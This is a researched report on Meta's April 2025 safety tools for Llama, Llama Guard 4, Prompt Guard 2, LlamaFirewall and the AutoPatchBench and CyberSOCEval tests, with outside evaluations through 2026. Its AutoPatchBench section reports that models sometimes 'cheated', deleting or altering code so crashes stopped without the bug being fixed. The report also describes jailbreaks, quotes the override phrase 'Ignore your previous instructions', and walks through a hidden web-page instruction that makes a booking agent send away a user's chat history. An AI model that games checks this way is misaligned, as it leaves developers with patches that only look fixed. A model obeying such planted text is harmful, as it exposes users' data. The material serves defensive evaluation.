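# Meta's LlamaCon Protections Announcement of April 2025: Llama Guard 4, LlamaFirewall, the Llama Defenders Program and WhatsApp Private Processing

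## What Meta announced and why it puts safeguards around the model

Llama is Meta's family of open-weight AI language models. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run or change the models on their own machines. Meta can't inspect or block requests to those copies, as it could if it served the models only from its own computers. Since 2023, it has published separate safety tools for developers who build products on Llama.

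On April 29, 2025, the day of LlamaCon, its first event for Llama developers, Meta announced a new set of protection tools in a blog post, *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025). One part of the post presents filters for developers. Another part, for security teams, describes tests of how well AI systems help defend computer networks. It also introduces the Llama Defenders Program, which gives partner organizations access to further tools. The last part previews Private Processing, a way to run AI on WhatsApp messages without letting Meta or WhatsApp read them. That day, developers could download much, but not all, of what Meta announced.

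| Item | Purpose | Status on April 29, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Labels text and images as safe or unsafe | Download; also in the Llama API, itself a limited preview |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (two sizes) | Flags prompts that attack a model | Download |
| LlamaFirewall | Runs several security scanners around an AI agent (a model that takes actions, such as browsing or running code) | Download |
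| AutoPatchBench | Tests whether AI can repair security flaws in software | Download |
| CyberSOC Eval | Tests AI on the work of a security operations center | Announced, with release to follow |
| Automated Sensitive Doc Classification Tool | Labels internal documents by sensitivity | On GitHub |
| Llama Generated Audio Detector and Llama Audio Watermark Detector | Detect AI-generated audio, for instance in phone scams | AT&T, Bell Canada and Zendesk; others could ask for information |
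| Private Processing | Runs AI on private WhatsApp messages | Preview only |

NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025) confirms that Llama Guard 4 was released on April 29 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Unveils New Advances in AI Security and Privacy Protection* (2025) reported that one of the two security tests, AutoPatchBench, was already on GitHub and that the other, CyberSOC Eval, was due in a few weeks.

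### Earlier versions and basic terms

Meta began this line of work in December 2023 with an umbrella project, Purple Llama. The name comes from security practice, where a red team attacks a system, a blue team defends it, and "purple" work combines the two. Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) introduced the first Llama Guard and CyberSec Eval, a set of tests for whether models write insecure code or help attackers.

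Meta released new filters with its new models. The April edition of Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) paired Llama 3 with Llama Guard 2, which covered a broader list of hazards. By July 2024, the package for Llama 3.1 contained Llama Guard 3, the first Prompt Guard, and Code Shield, which scans for insecure code. The 2025 tools accompany Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta announced on April 5 in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025).

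Llama Guard is a guard model, a separate model that reads a prompt or an answer and labels it as acceptable or not. Its recall is the share of harmful items it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags by mistake. Even a small false positive rate matters, because harmless traffic usually far outnumbers harmful traffic. If 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful, a filter with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% catches 70 of them, misses 30, and blocks 990 harmless answers. In Meta's own English-language test, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11%, though everyday traffic may be easier to sort than a test set.

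Prompt Guard screens for attacks, not harmful topics. Meta's documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, distinguishes two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user gives the model a malicious instruction meant to override its safety training. In a prompt injection, material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, contains hidden instructions that redirect the model, and the user is often the victim.

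### The argument for system-level safety

Meta uses "system-level safety" to mean securing the whole application, including its filters, rather than the language model alone. The company argues for this approach at greatest length in the July 2024 edition of its *Responsible Use Guide* for developers.

A model is only one component of a product. The developer chooses the product's purpose, its audience and the tools the model can use, so the developer is the one who can decide what the product may produce. Acceptable content varies between products. A term that is sexually suggestive in one setting is ordinary vocabulary in a medical one, laws vary by region and sector, and a product for children needs stricter rules than one for adults. A single policy trained into the model's weights would be a poor fit for many of the developers who download it.

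Meta tells developers to expect that safeguards tuned into a model will work imperfectly and that attackers may subvert them. Removing too much unsafe material from the training data may also leave a model unable to recognize such material later.

A separate filter avoids part of this because the developer can tighten, loosen or replace it without changing the main model. Meta had named customization as its aim for Llama Guard in 2023. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, the Meta team behind LlamaFirewall, say that anyone who can write a text-search pattern or a prompt can quickly update an agent's guardrails. Retraining a model after each new attack would take far longer.

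If developers are in charge, they are also responsible for assessing and reducing the risks, and Meta's guide explicitly assigns them that job. On its *Llama Protections* page, Meta advises developers to filter all inputs and outputs by their own content guidelines, and concedes that no single guardrail fits every case. A small team that downloads Llama without following this guidance gets only the protection that Meta trained into the model.

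### One request, two places to stop it

Meta's sample code for Llama Guard 4 uses the question "how do I make a bomb?" With input filtering, Llama Guard 4 checks the question before the main model receives it. It returns "unsafe" and the code S9, for indiscriminate weapons, and the application can stop there. With output filtering, the main model responds to the question and Llama Guard 4 checks the response. It should label a refusal safe, in which case the user sees it, and label instructions unsafe, in which case the application withholds them. Developers can use both filters at once.

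Input filtering catches problems earlier than output filtering, but it judges the question without seeing the answer. In the model card, a technical description that NVIDIA reproduces, Meta reports that input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering in some internal tests, but also raised the overall refusal rate more. Meta does not say how large these differences were, and warns that other developers' results may vary.

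Some of the extra refusals affect people with legitimate questions. Meta's guide gives the example of a user who asks how a Ponzi scheme operates. That user could be a fraudster or a worried investor, and a filter strict enough to refuse the fraudster will probably refuse the investor too. Meta concludes that developers probably cannot avoid such trade-offs and can only choose how to balance them.

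### The operator who leaves the filters out

These protections depend on developers choosing to use the filters. Someone who downloads Llama to write scam emails can run it without Llama Guard. New America's *Responsible Use*, a 2023 think-tank analysis, presents the first edition of Meta's guide as the company's response to one of the central fears about open source AI. The guide is a weak response to deliberate misuse by an operator because it can only offer advice. The Llama 4 model card, which appears in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, has the same weakness. In it, Meta writes that developers "should deploy" the filters and that its own demonstration applications include them by default.

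Meta has other measures against a malicious operator. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* binds everyone who uses the Llama 3 models, but it is a contract term and gives Meta no technical control. Safety training inside the model is harder to skip. Meta relied on it more openly in October 2026, when it released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model from Muse, the family that followed Llama. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) quotes the model card, which says Meta added safety training to make this version "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". Meta nearly concedes the objection here, since it plans for people who run the model without guardrails. Lambert, who writes about open models, estimates that the added training probably lowers the model's score on a general capability index by one point, which is a small loss. But an operator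 who holds the weights can also retrain them, so the added training makes misuse harder without ruling it out.

The remaining option is to withhold the weights, as Meta did with Muse Wonder, a stronger model from the same month. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as the reasons.

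The filters protect an honest developer's product against users who try jailbreaks and strangers who plant instructions in web pages that the product will read. They can also catch harmful answers and insecure code that a model produces with no attacker involved. They do not stop an operator who means harm. The system-level argument is a good reason to build products with filters, but it does not settle whether Meta should release the weights of any particular model.

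### Reception at launch

News coverage in the days after LlamaCon mostly repeated Meta's account. SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools* went through the announcement item by item. The Hacker News (2025) took its description of LlamaFirewall's design from Meta's GitHub text, and Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall* drew on comments from Chennabasappa, first author of the LlamaFirewall paper. Infosecurity Magazine was slightly more cautious and presented several of the promises as Meta's claims, but it reported no tests of them.

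The magazine also quoted one outsider, Jeff Boudier, who works on product and growth at Hugging Face. He called Llama Guard 4 the "best thing out of LlamaCon". Hugging Face is an interested party because it hosts the model and has been a Purple Llama partner since 2023.

Willison (2023), a software developer who blogs about language models, complained that Purple Llama's first documents mentioned prompt injection only once and misdescribed it as an attempt to get around content restrictions. Willison thought the problem was far more important than anything CyberSec Eval measured, and guessed that Meta, like everyone else, had no idea how to fix it. The wrong description was still in Meta's guide in July 2024, even though the first Prompt Guard, part of the same Llama 3.1 package, already had a separate label for injections. Prompt Guard 2 dropped that label, which Meta calls a simplification,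 and sorts prompts only into benign and malicious. LlamaFirewall added a check for agents that drift away from the user's goal. Meta had therefore begun to address Willison's complaint before 2025 and went further with LlamaFirewall, though these tools detect some attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

### The tools and Meta's models in 2026

Meta still recommends the tools. In late August 2026, the menu on its developer site, as shown on the *Muse Spark 1.3* page, listed Llama Protections and the Llama Defenders Program under "Safety", and that month Meta told developers in its documentation to move to Prompt Guard 2. There is less sign of new development. In March 2026, eleven months after releasing Llama Guard 4, Meta described it as its latest safeguard model in its reference pages, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

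Some of Meta's newer models are open and others are closed. *Life After Llama*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, treats the first Muse Spark, a closed model from April 2026, as a break with the Llama strategy. Meta returned to open weights on August 10 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). On October 12, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the closed model of that name, available through the company's own API. Three days later, Meta released the weights of a much larger open model with *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), and has 816 billion parameters. Its licence is more restrictive than Glimmer's.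 Lambert notes that companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement.

Meta also follows the system-level design in its own products. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes a personal agent in which separate models and classifiers inspect requests to the main model and its responses. They run outside the compartment where the agent works, because Meta assumes that the agent may be under attack. For outside developers, the Muse Spark Open card recommends additional guardrails suited to each use. Meta's own filters for this purpose, as shown on its developer site in August 2026, were still those of April 2025.

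## The filters: Llama Guard 4, Prompt Guard 2 and LlamaFirewall

Meta published its own test results for Llama Guard 4, Prompt Guard 2 and LlamaFirewall. Outside researchers have since tested Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2 on other data and mostly found weaker results.

### How Meta built Llama Guard 4

Llama Guard 4 is a cut-down version of Llama 4 Scout, which has a "mixture of experts" design. Some of Scout's layers contain seventeen blocks of parameters, called experts. One of these, the shared expert, processes every token (a word or piece of a word). A small component called a router selects which of the other sixteen also process it. Meta deleted the router and those sixteen experts from each of these layers and kept the shared expert. This made Llama Guard 4 a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token. It has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single GPU.

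After the cut, Meta trained the model to classify without any further general training. According to a copy of the model card on Hugging Face, the training data came from the text and image versions of Llama Guard 3, plus added examples in several languages and others that mostly contained two to five images. Text-only examples outnumbered examples with images by about three to one.

To classify a message, the application fills in a template, which Meta prints in its documentation. The template contains a list of hazard categories and the conversation so far, and asks for a verdict on the last message only. There are 14 categories:

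- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation (S1 to S4)
- defamation, specialized advice, privacy and intellectual property (S5 to S8)
- indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, and sexual content (S9 to S12)
- elections, and abuse of code interpreters (S13 and S14)

The first thirteen categories follow a standard list from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Meta added the last. Llama Guard 4 is a language model, so it writes its verdict as text, such as "unsafe" on one line and "S9" on the next. When the application checks an answer instead of a question, the template includes both, because the question helps clarify the answer. Developers can rewrite the category descriptions in the template to change the policy without retraining the model.

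### Meta's results for Llama Guard 4

Meta tested the model as a filter for answers, using in-house data. F1 in the table below combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. Figures in brackets are percentage-point changes from Llama Guard 3.

| Test | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69% (+4) | 11% (−3) | 61% (+8) |
| Seven other languages | 43% (−2) | 3% (−1) | 51% (0) |
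| Single image | 41% (+10) | 9% (0) | 38% (+8) |
| Several images | 61% (+20) | 9% (−1) | 52% (+17) |

Llama Guard 4 made its largest gain over its predecessor in the multi-image test, but the comparison was uneven. The older model accepts only one image, so Meta showed it only the last image of each set. In the fairer single-image test, Llama Guard 4's recall was 10 points higher, but it still missed 59% of the harmful answers. In languages other than English, it missed 57%, slightly more than its predecessor.

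At Meta's rates, Llama Guard 4 flags more safe answers than unsafe ones, even when unsafe answers are fairly common. If 500 of 10,000 English answers are unsafe, it catches 345, misses 155 and wrongly flags 1,045 safe ones, about three for each unsafe answer it catches.

Meta lists several other limits. Judging content about defamation, intellectual property or elections can require current facts that a classifier lacks, and Meta recommends more complex systems for products where those categories matter most. The model can't judge an image without accompanying text, and that text should be in English. It also doesn't support AI-generated images, which is a problem for any product that accepts pictures from the public.

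### Outside tests of Llama Guard 4

Meta says Llama Guard 4 roughly matches or exceeds Llama Guard 3 overall, and offers it as a drop-in replacement. Outside tests on text suggest it performs worse than Llama Guard 3-8B, the older text model with 8 billion parameters.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the makers of a rival guard model, averaged results over public English datasets. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from two Chinese universities, did much the same. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, introduced a new test in English and Chinese. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026), from HiveTraceLab, another maker of guard models, reran 35 guards, and the table gives its results on Aegis 2.0, a public English dataset. All figures are F1 scores out of 100.

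| Outside test | Prompts: Llama Guard 4 | Prompts: Llama Guard 3-8B | Answers: Llama Guard 4 | Answers: Llama Guard 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | 75.9 | 79.4 | 67.5 | 70.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | 65.5 | 68.8 | 64.4 | 65.1 |
| Wu and colleagues | 66.5 | 73.1 | 62.9 | 66.0 |
| Oblakov and colleagues | 71 | 76 | 63 | 64 |

Llama Guard 4 and Llama Guard 3-8B differ modestly in English and more in other languages. In the Qwen3Guard report's multilingual test of answers, Llama Guard 4 scored 66.4 in English and averaged 53.4 across all the languages, while Llama Guard 3-8B scored 69.7 and 65.8. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces another competing guard, reports a similar gap in its multilingual test, where Llama Guard 4 averaged 63.3 and Llama Guard 3-8B averaged 75.2.

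There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. Most of the testers were promoting a guard of their own, and several reused the same public datasets, so the tests don't independently confirm one another. Wu and colleagues had no competing guard to promote, but most of their labels came from a majority vote of three language models. There are also exceptions, such as the Russian requests that Oblakov and colleagues deliberately garbled. On these, Llama Guard 4 had a higher F1 than the older model (78 against 72), though it wrongly flagged 24% of the harmless requests, against the older model's 8%.

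Meta left competitors out of its own results because their models follow different content policies. That is a fair reason not to rank Llama Guard 4 against Qwen3Guard on someone else's data, but it explains little of the gap with Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained on the same 14 categories. Llama Guard 4 is most likely no better than its predecessor on text, and probably worse outside English. It is also slower. Liu and colleagues measured 62 milliseconds per item, against 29 for Llama Guard 3. Developers who filter only text have reason to compare the two before switching. These comparisons did not cover images, where the case for the newer model is stronger.

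Newer guards have overtaken both. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the smallest Qwen3Guard model scored 85.5 on prompts, though it is a twentieth the size of Llama Guard 4. The test also covered the intermediate reasoning that many current models write before they answer, which can contain harmful detail even when the final answer is a refusal. On this reasoning, Llama Guard 4 scored 50.7 and the best guard scored 84.3.

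### Prompt Guard 2

Prompt Guard 2 has a much narrower purpose. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* defines a malicious prompt as one that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. "Ignore your previous instructions" counts even if the request that follows is harmless or the attack would fail.

Meta dropped the old "injection" label because it covered any text that might lead a model to follow instructions by accident, which proved too broad to be useful. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), an outside study, found that the first Prompt Guard, which had that label, caught 90% of attacks hidden in retrieved documents but also flagged 69% of the harmless documents. Manuals and how-to guides are full of instructions, and a filter that can't see the user's question has trouble telling those instructions from planted ones.

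Prompt Guard 2 processes at most 512 tokens at a time, roughly a page of text, so developers have to split longer documents into pieces and scan each one.

Meta also changed the training to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar text. For each prompt, the model produces two raw scores, *b* for benign and *m* for malicious. The method that Meta adapted, from a paper called *Energy Based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combines them into a quantity called energy:

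E(x) = −log(exp(b) + exp(m))

Energy is strongly negative when either score is very large. Meta kept the usual training loss, cross-entropy, and added a penalty for large negative energy on benign prompts. The card describes this penalty only in words, but a loss of the following form fits the description, with the second term applied to benign prompts alone:

loss = cross-entropy + λ · max(0, k − E(x))²

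Here λ sets the weight of the penalty, and *k* is the energy below which it applies. If *k* = −5, a benign prompt with scores of 2 and −2 has an energy of about −2 and incurs no penalty, though the model already gives it a 98% chance of being benign. Scores of 10 and −10 give an energy of about −10, so the penalty applies. Training therefore does not reward ever greater certainty about harmless examples the model has memorized.

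Meta released Prompt Guard 2 in two sizes, named for their parameter counts of 86 million and 22 million, which exclude the vocabulary. In Meta's results below, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2, 86M | Version 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate, English | 21.2% | 97.5% | 88.7% |
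| AUC, English | .987 | .998 | .995 |
| AUC, multilingual | .983 | .995 | .942 |
| Attacks prevented in an agent test, at a 3% loss of utility | 67.6% | 81.2% | 78.4% |
| Time per check | 92.4 ms | 92.4 ms | 19.3 ms |

Meta says the small model cuts latency and computing costs by 75% with "minimal performance trade-offs". The speed claim holds up, and in the agent test the small model loses less than three points. But it misses 11.3% of English jailbreaks, compared with 2.5% for the larger model. In other languages, its AUC is lower than that of the version it replaces. The model card lists this weakness as a limitation, due to the lack of multilingual training in the small model's base. Calling the trade-offs "minimal" is reasonable for an English-only product that needs speed, but misleading for most others.

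In an outside test, *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) found much lower recall for the 86M model on trigger-based injections, a type of attack on agents. At its default threshold, the model caught 13.6% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 0.08% of the harmless text. Its AUC was .931, so it still ranked most attacks above most harmless text, but the default threshold was too high for this material. Meta had tested the model on direct jailbreaks, using a threshold chosen to give 1% false positives.

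Further training on similar examples closed most of the gap, which supports Meta's advice to fine-tune the model on each application's own data. But as the filter got better at catching attacks planted in Wikipedia text, its false positive rate on harmless Wikipedia text rose from zero to 47%, while on every other source it stayed at or below 3%. An average over all sources would have hidden much of this increase, so a developer who fine-tunes the model should test it on each kind of text separately.

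### LlamaFirewall

An agent acts on the untrusted material it reads, so one successful prompt injection can do more damage than a bad answer in a chat window. LlamaFirewall places scanners at several points in the agent's work. Chennabasappa and colleagues report that Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to New York, as in the sample code on PyPI, the main index of Python packages. The agent opens a travel review site, where a hidden instruction tells it to forget earlier orders and send the user's chat history to another site. The instruction follows an example in a summary of the paper by Chennabasappa and colleagues. A filter for harmful content would miss it because it contains nothing toxic.

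Prompt Guard 2 scans the page first. The hidden text openly tries to override the agent's instructions, so this is the kind of attack it should catch. The next scanner, AlignmentCheck, is meant for subtler instructions that might get past Prompt Guard 2. Meta's *AlignmentCheck* page describes a language model that reads the record of the agent's reasoning and actions and compares it with the user's stated goal. Sending away a chat history doesn't help book a flight, so AlignmentCheck should flag the step, and LlamaFirewall then stops the agent.

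If the agent also writes code, such as a script to compare fares, CodeShield checks it for insecure patterns without running it. For example, a database query might insert a user's text unchecked, which lets an attacker alter the query. According to Meta's *CodeShield* page, a quick scan of under 100 milliseconds is enough for about 90% of cases, and the rest get a deeper scan. CodeShield covers eight programming languages and more than 50 types of weakness. In Meta's test, 96% of its warnings were correct and it found 79% of the insecure code.

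Meta tested the defenses against injection on AgentDojo, a set of simulated work environments, including an office, a bank and a travel agency. According to Invariant Labs, each environment contains tools for the agent, tasks from the user and goals for an attacker. The test measures how often the attacker succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task. The newsletter article *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that Meta ran it with ten language models.

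| Defense | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% |
| Both | 1.75% |

The combination stopped about 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It also reduced the share of tasks completed from 47.7% to 42.7%, according to *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026), a developer guide to using the tool with OpenAI's coding agent. That is a loss of about one in ten of the tasks the agents would have finished without it. This seems a good tradeoff for an agent with access to bank accounts, but it is harder to justify for one that only summarizes public web pages.

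AlignmentCheck accounts for much of the benefit, but Chennabasappa and colleagues call it "still experimental". In Meta's tests it relied on Llama 4 Maverick, a far larger model than Prompt Guard 2, which makes it slower and more expensive. On a private Meta dataset it detected 83% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.5%. Meta describes it on the *LlamaFirewall Architecture* page as working with "opaque or black-box models", but according to the developer guide, it has little to audit when a model shows few of its reasoning steps.

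The 1.75% figure comes from a fixed set of attacks, and the guide cites research in which attackers who adapted to similar guardrails succeeded more than half the time.

The agents in Meta's test are also out of date. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the newer model DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% of its tasks with no filter, and AgentDojo-style fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. A filter can prevent few successful fixed attacks on such a model, but it can disrupt many tasks the model would otherwise complete. PIGuard, a different injection detector, reduced the fixed attacks' success rate on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero and also lowered the share of tasks completed to 54.4%. LlamaFirewall might do better or worse, but Meta's five-point loss, measured on weaker agents in 2025, is a poor guide to how much it would reduce task completion with a current model.

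## Help for security teams: CyberSecEval 4 and the Llama Defenders Program

Meta's announcement also offered help to security teams, who defend networks and software whether or not a product uses Llama. Part of this help was CyberSecEval 4, a new version of the security test suite that Meta began under Purple Llama. Earlier versions mainly measured the risks that a model creates. CyberSecEval 3 covered eight of these, according to SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, from helping with phishing and network attacks to writing insecure code. Version 4 adds two tests of defensive work: AutoPatchBench, which tests whether AI can repair software flaws, and CyberSOCEval, which tests whether it can answer the kinds of questions that security analysts face.

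### How AutoPatchBench works

Fuzzing is a way to find bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs until one makes it crash. Meta illustrates it with a short function in the programming language C. The function copies text into a space in memory, called a buffer, that holds eight characters, and it never checks how long the text is:

`strcpy(buffer, input);`

Sooner or later the fuzzer supplies a longer text. The function writes past the end of the buffer and the program crashes. An attacker may be able to exploit the same flaw to corrupt memory on purpose. Meta's repair copies at most seven characters and then adds the marker that ends a text in C:

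`strncpy(buffer, input, sizeof(buffer) - 1);`
`buffer[sizeof(buffer) - 1] = '\0';`

A patch can stop a crash and still be wrong. This one silently cuts long texts short, which might be harmless in a greeting but not in an account number. A model could also delete the copying step altogether, and the program would no longer crash or do its job. AutoPatchBench therefore applies three checks in order:

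1. The patched program builds, and the original input no longer crashes it.
2. The program survives another ten minutes of fuzzing.
3. The program behaves like the version that human developers repaired.

For the third check, the benchmark runs both versions on many inputs under a debugger. It pauses each version after the patched code has finished and compares the values in memory, such as a function's arguments and result. It runs each input three times to identify values that change at random between runs, and ignores them.

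The bugs come from ARVO, a public collection of more than 5,000 flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz service found in open source projects. For the launch version, Meta kept 136 bugs in C and C++ that it could reproduce reliably and that came with a working human fix. It also made an easier set, AutoPatchBench-Lite, from 113 bugs whose cause lies within a single function. Meta's *Running the AutoPatch Benchmark* documentation lists 142 and 120 cases, so anyone comparing scores needs to know which edition each tester used.

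### What Meta found in 2025

Meta tested several language models on the Lite set with a simple patch generator. The generator gives the model the crash report and the source code of the functions named in it, then prompts the model to rewrite one function. If the patched program doesn't build or still crashes, the generator sends the model the error message and prompts it to try again.

The models produced patches that passed the first check for about 60% of the bugs, but patches that passed all three for only 5 to 11%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate, for example, fell from 61.1% to 5.3%. Meta drew no conclusion about which model was best, because the differences were within the margin of error. It noticed that models sometimes "cheated" by changing or removing code to prevent the crash without fixing its cause. They did this more often when the generator repeatedly prompted them to retry in the same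 conversation.

Meta also checked its automatic scoring. Llama 4 Maverick had produced 73 patches, and security experts reviewed 44 that had survived the extra fuzzing and judged 5 correct. The automatic comparison passed 12: the 5 correct patches and 7 wrong ones.

So more than half of the patches that AutoPatchBench counted as correct were wrong. The twelve that passed are 10.6% of the Lite set, about the top of the range Meta reported, and the five that were correct are 4.4%. If the experts saw every patch that survived fuzzing, Maverick's real success rate was closer to 4% than to 11%. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a patch is right, but the comparison is still useful as a screen because it rejected 32 of the 39 wrong patches, which saved the experts from reviewing them.

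The review gives less evidence on whether the comparison also rejects good patches. The comparison accepted all five, but a test that wrongly rejected 45% of good patches would still accept five in a row about one time in twenty. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, think such rejections are likely enough to matter, because two programs can produce the same results with different intermediate values. They also find the second check, fuzzing, too weak. Ordinary fuzzing is designed to reach as much of a program as possible, so it seldom finds other inputs that trigger the same bug. When they started a fuzzer from the known crash instead, it found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per bug, against 4 for ordinary fuzzing.

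### Patching in 2026

Meta's scores are now mainly of historical interest. The models are old, and Meta acknowledged that the generator could not repair a bug whose cause lay outside the functions in the crash report, because it had no access to that code.

Shen and colleagues built their own benchmark from 213 such bugs in C and C++. They gave 11 coding agents the full source code and, in most cases, a budget of $5 per bug. A patch had to stop every crashing input the researchers had found, match the output of a correctly repaired program on harmless inputs, and pass the project's own tests. OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 59.2% of the tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 solved 56.8%. Both stopped more than 97% of the original crashes. A larger budget barely helped Codex, which reached 61.5% with $15 per bug and gained nothing from another $10. Sixty-seven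 of the tasks went unsolved by any agent.

The most common failure was adding a check where the program crashed rather than where the fault began. In one case, Codex enlarged a buffer just before the point where it overflowed, but other inputs carried the same bad values to different parts of memory and crashed the program there.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, found a similar gap on 112 bugs in C or C++, Go and Rust projects, using tests that the projects' developers had written to accompany their own fixes. One of the C bugs was in the PHP interpreter's `range()` function, which produces a list of numbers. It crashed when called with a number and an empty list. A defensive patch could make the function reject every argument of an unexpected type, which stops the crash and passes all the older tests. But PHP is supposed to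 accept a number together with a numeral written as text, and only the developers' new test shows that the patch breaks this.

| Test | System | Original crash stopped | Stricter checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPatchBench-Lite, 2025 | Several models with Meta's generator | About 60% | 5–11% |
| Le and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |
| Shen and colleagues, 2026 | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% |

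These tests use different bugs, agents and checks, so the rise does not measure only the models' progress. The rise is probably still real, since the three best agents solved more than half of the bugs in PatchBench, which are of a kind that Meta considered hard.

Models may also have seen the bugs and their fixes in training, since both are public. On an older benchmark, Shen and colleagues found that 25% of agents' patches were extremely similar to the human fix. Some of that is surely coincidence, since a simple bug often has one obvious repair. To make copying harder in PatchBench, the researchers moved the bugs into newer versions of each project and rewrote the surrounding code. AutoPatchBench has no such protection, so a high score on it today would be hard to interpret.

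Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026, updated November 5) also draws on ARVO and covers newer models. The top score was 80.4%, for a model listed as "Wonder", probably Meta's own Muse Wonder. The score combines finding bugs with repairing them, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the table. Vals AI also counts a refusal as a failure, and a refusal is no more useful than a bad answer to a security team that needs a patch. Refusals may explain better than skill why OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored only 41% while the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna scored 76%.

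A team that uses one of these agents can expect it to stop most reproducible crashes, but a developer who knows the code still needs to review the patches. A manual review found that even among the Codex patches that passed every check in PatchBench, 7.1% only partly fixed the cause.

### CyberSOCEval

A security operations center, or SOC, is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks. Meta built CyberSOCEval with the security company CrowdStrike to test AI on two parts of that team's work. Meta announced the benchmark in April 2025. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), the paper describing it, is dated September 15, and CrowdStrike announced in September that the benchmark was available.

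The 609 malware questions are about logs of real malicious programs. CrowdStrike ran each program in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it could do no harm, and logged the processes it started, the files it wrote and the addresses it contacted. The programs include ransomware, tools that steal passwords, and tools that switch off antivirus software. A simplified question in the paper is which Windows command most strongly suggests that a program is inserting its code into another one. The real questions include the full log, which can exceed 128,000 tokens, and up to ten possible answers.

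The other 588 questions test threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers and their methods. They draw on 45 reports from CrowdStrike and US government agencies. The model receives these reports as page images. Some questions require it to connect facts, for instance to work out how a group's use of a particular flaw affects a particular industry.

A question can have several correct options, and a model gets credit only if it selects all of them and no others. Random guessing would succeed on about 0.6% of the malware questions and 1.7% of the rest.

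Deason and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. The models got 23 to 34% of the malware questions right and 43 to 53% of the threat-intelligence questions. The first version of the paper gave lower malware scores, of 15 to 28%. Microsoft's security researchers reported a bug in the benchmark's code, and Deason and colleagues corrected the results in October 2025. The old range still circulates and remains in the summary table of the corrected paper.

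The researchers had expected models that reason at length before answering to have a large advantage, as they do in mathematics and coding, but did not find one. They suspect that these models had too little training in security reasoning. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) gives this some support, reporting that security training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the threat-intelligence questions from 6% to 19%. The all-or-nothing rule concealed much of the improvement, since the score rose from 10% to 52% on a measure that gives partial credit for overlap with the right options.

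### Is an exam a good test of an analyst?

SentinelOne, a competitor of CrowdStrike, published a detailed criticism of CyberSOCEval from its research group, SentinelLABS. A multiple-choice exam supplies the questions and the evidence, but analysts have to work out what to ask and gather the evidence themselves, with a queue of alerts, incomplete records and little time. They must also decide when to stop investigating and call for help. CyberSOCEval doesn't measure any of this, or the results a security team wants to improve, such as the time it takes to detect and contain an attack.

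SentinelLABS also objects that benchmark makers use language models to evaluate other language models, often from the same company. That objection is weaker here because, although Llama models wrote most of the questions, human experts checked and edited them, and a fixed rule determines the scores.

Deason and colleagues concede that multiple choice, which they chose because it is easy to repeat and interpret, is less realistic. They also warn that Llama models may have an advantage on questions written by other Llama models, and they caution against reading a score as a forecast of accuracy in a real SOC. They claim only that the benchmark can show which of two models reasons better about security. That seems fair, and it makes CyberSOCEval a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, though a company would still have to try the shortlisted models on its own alerts before relying on one.

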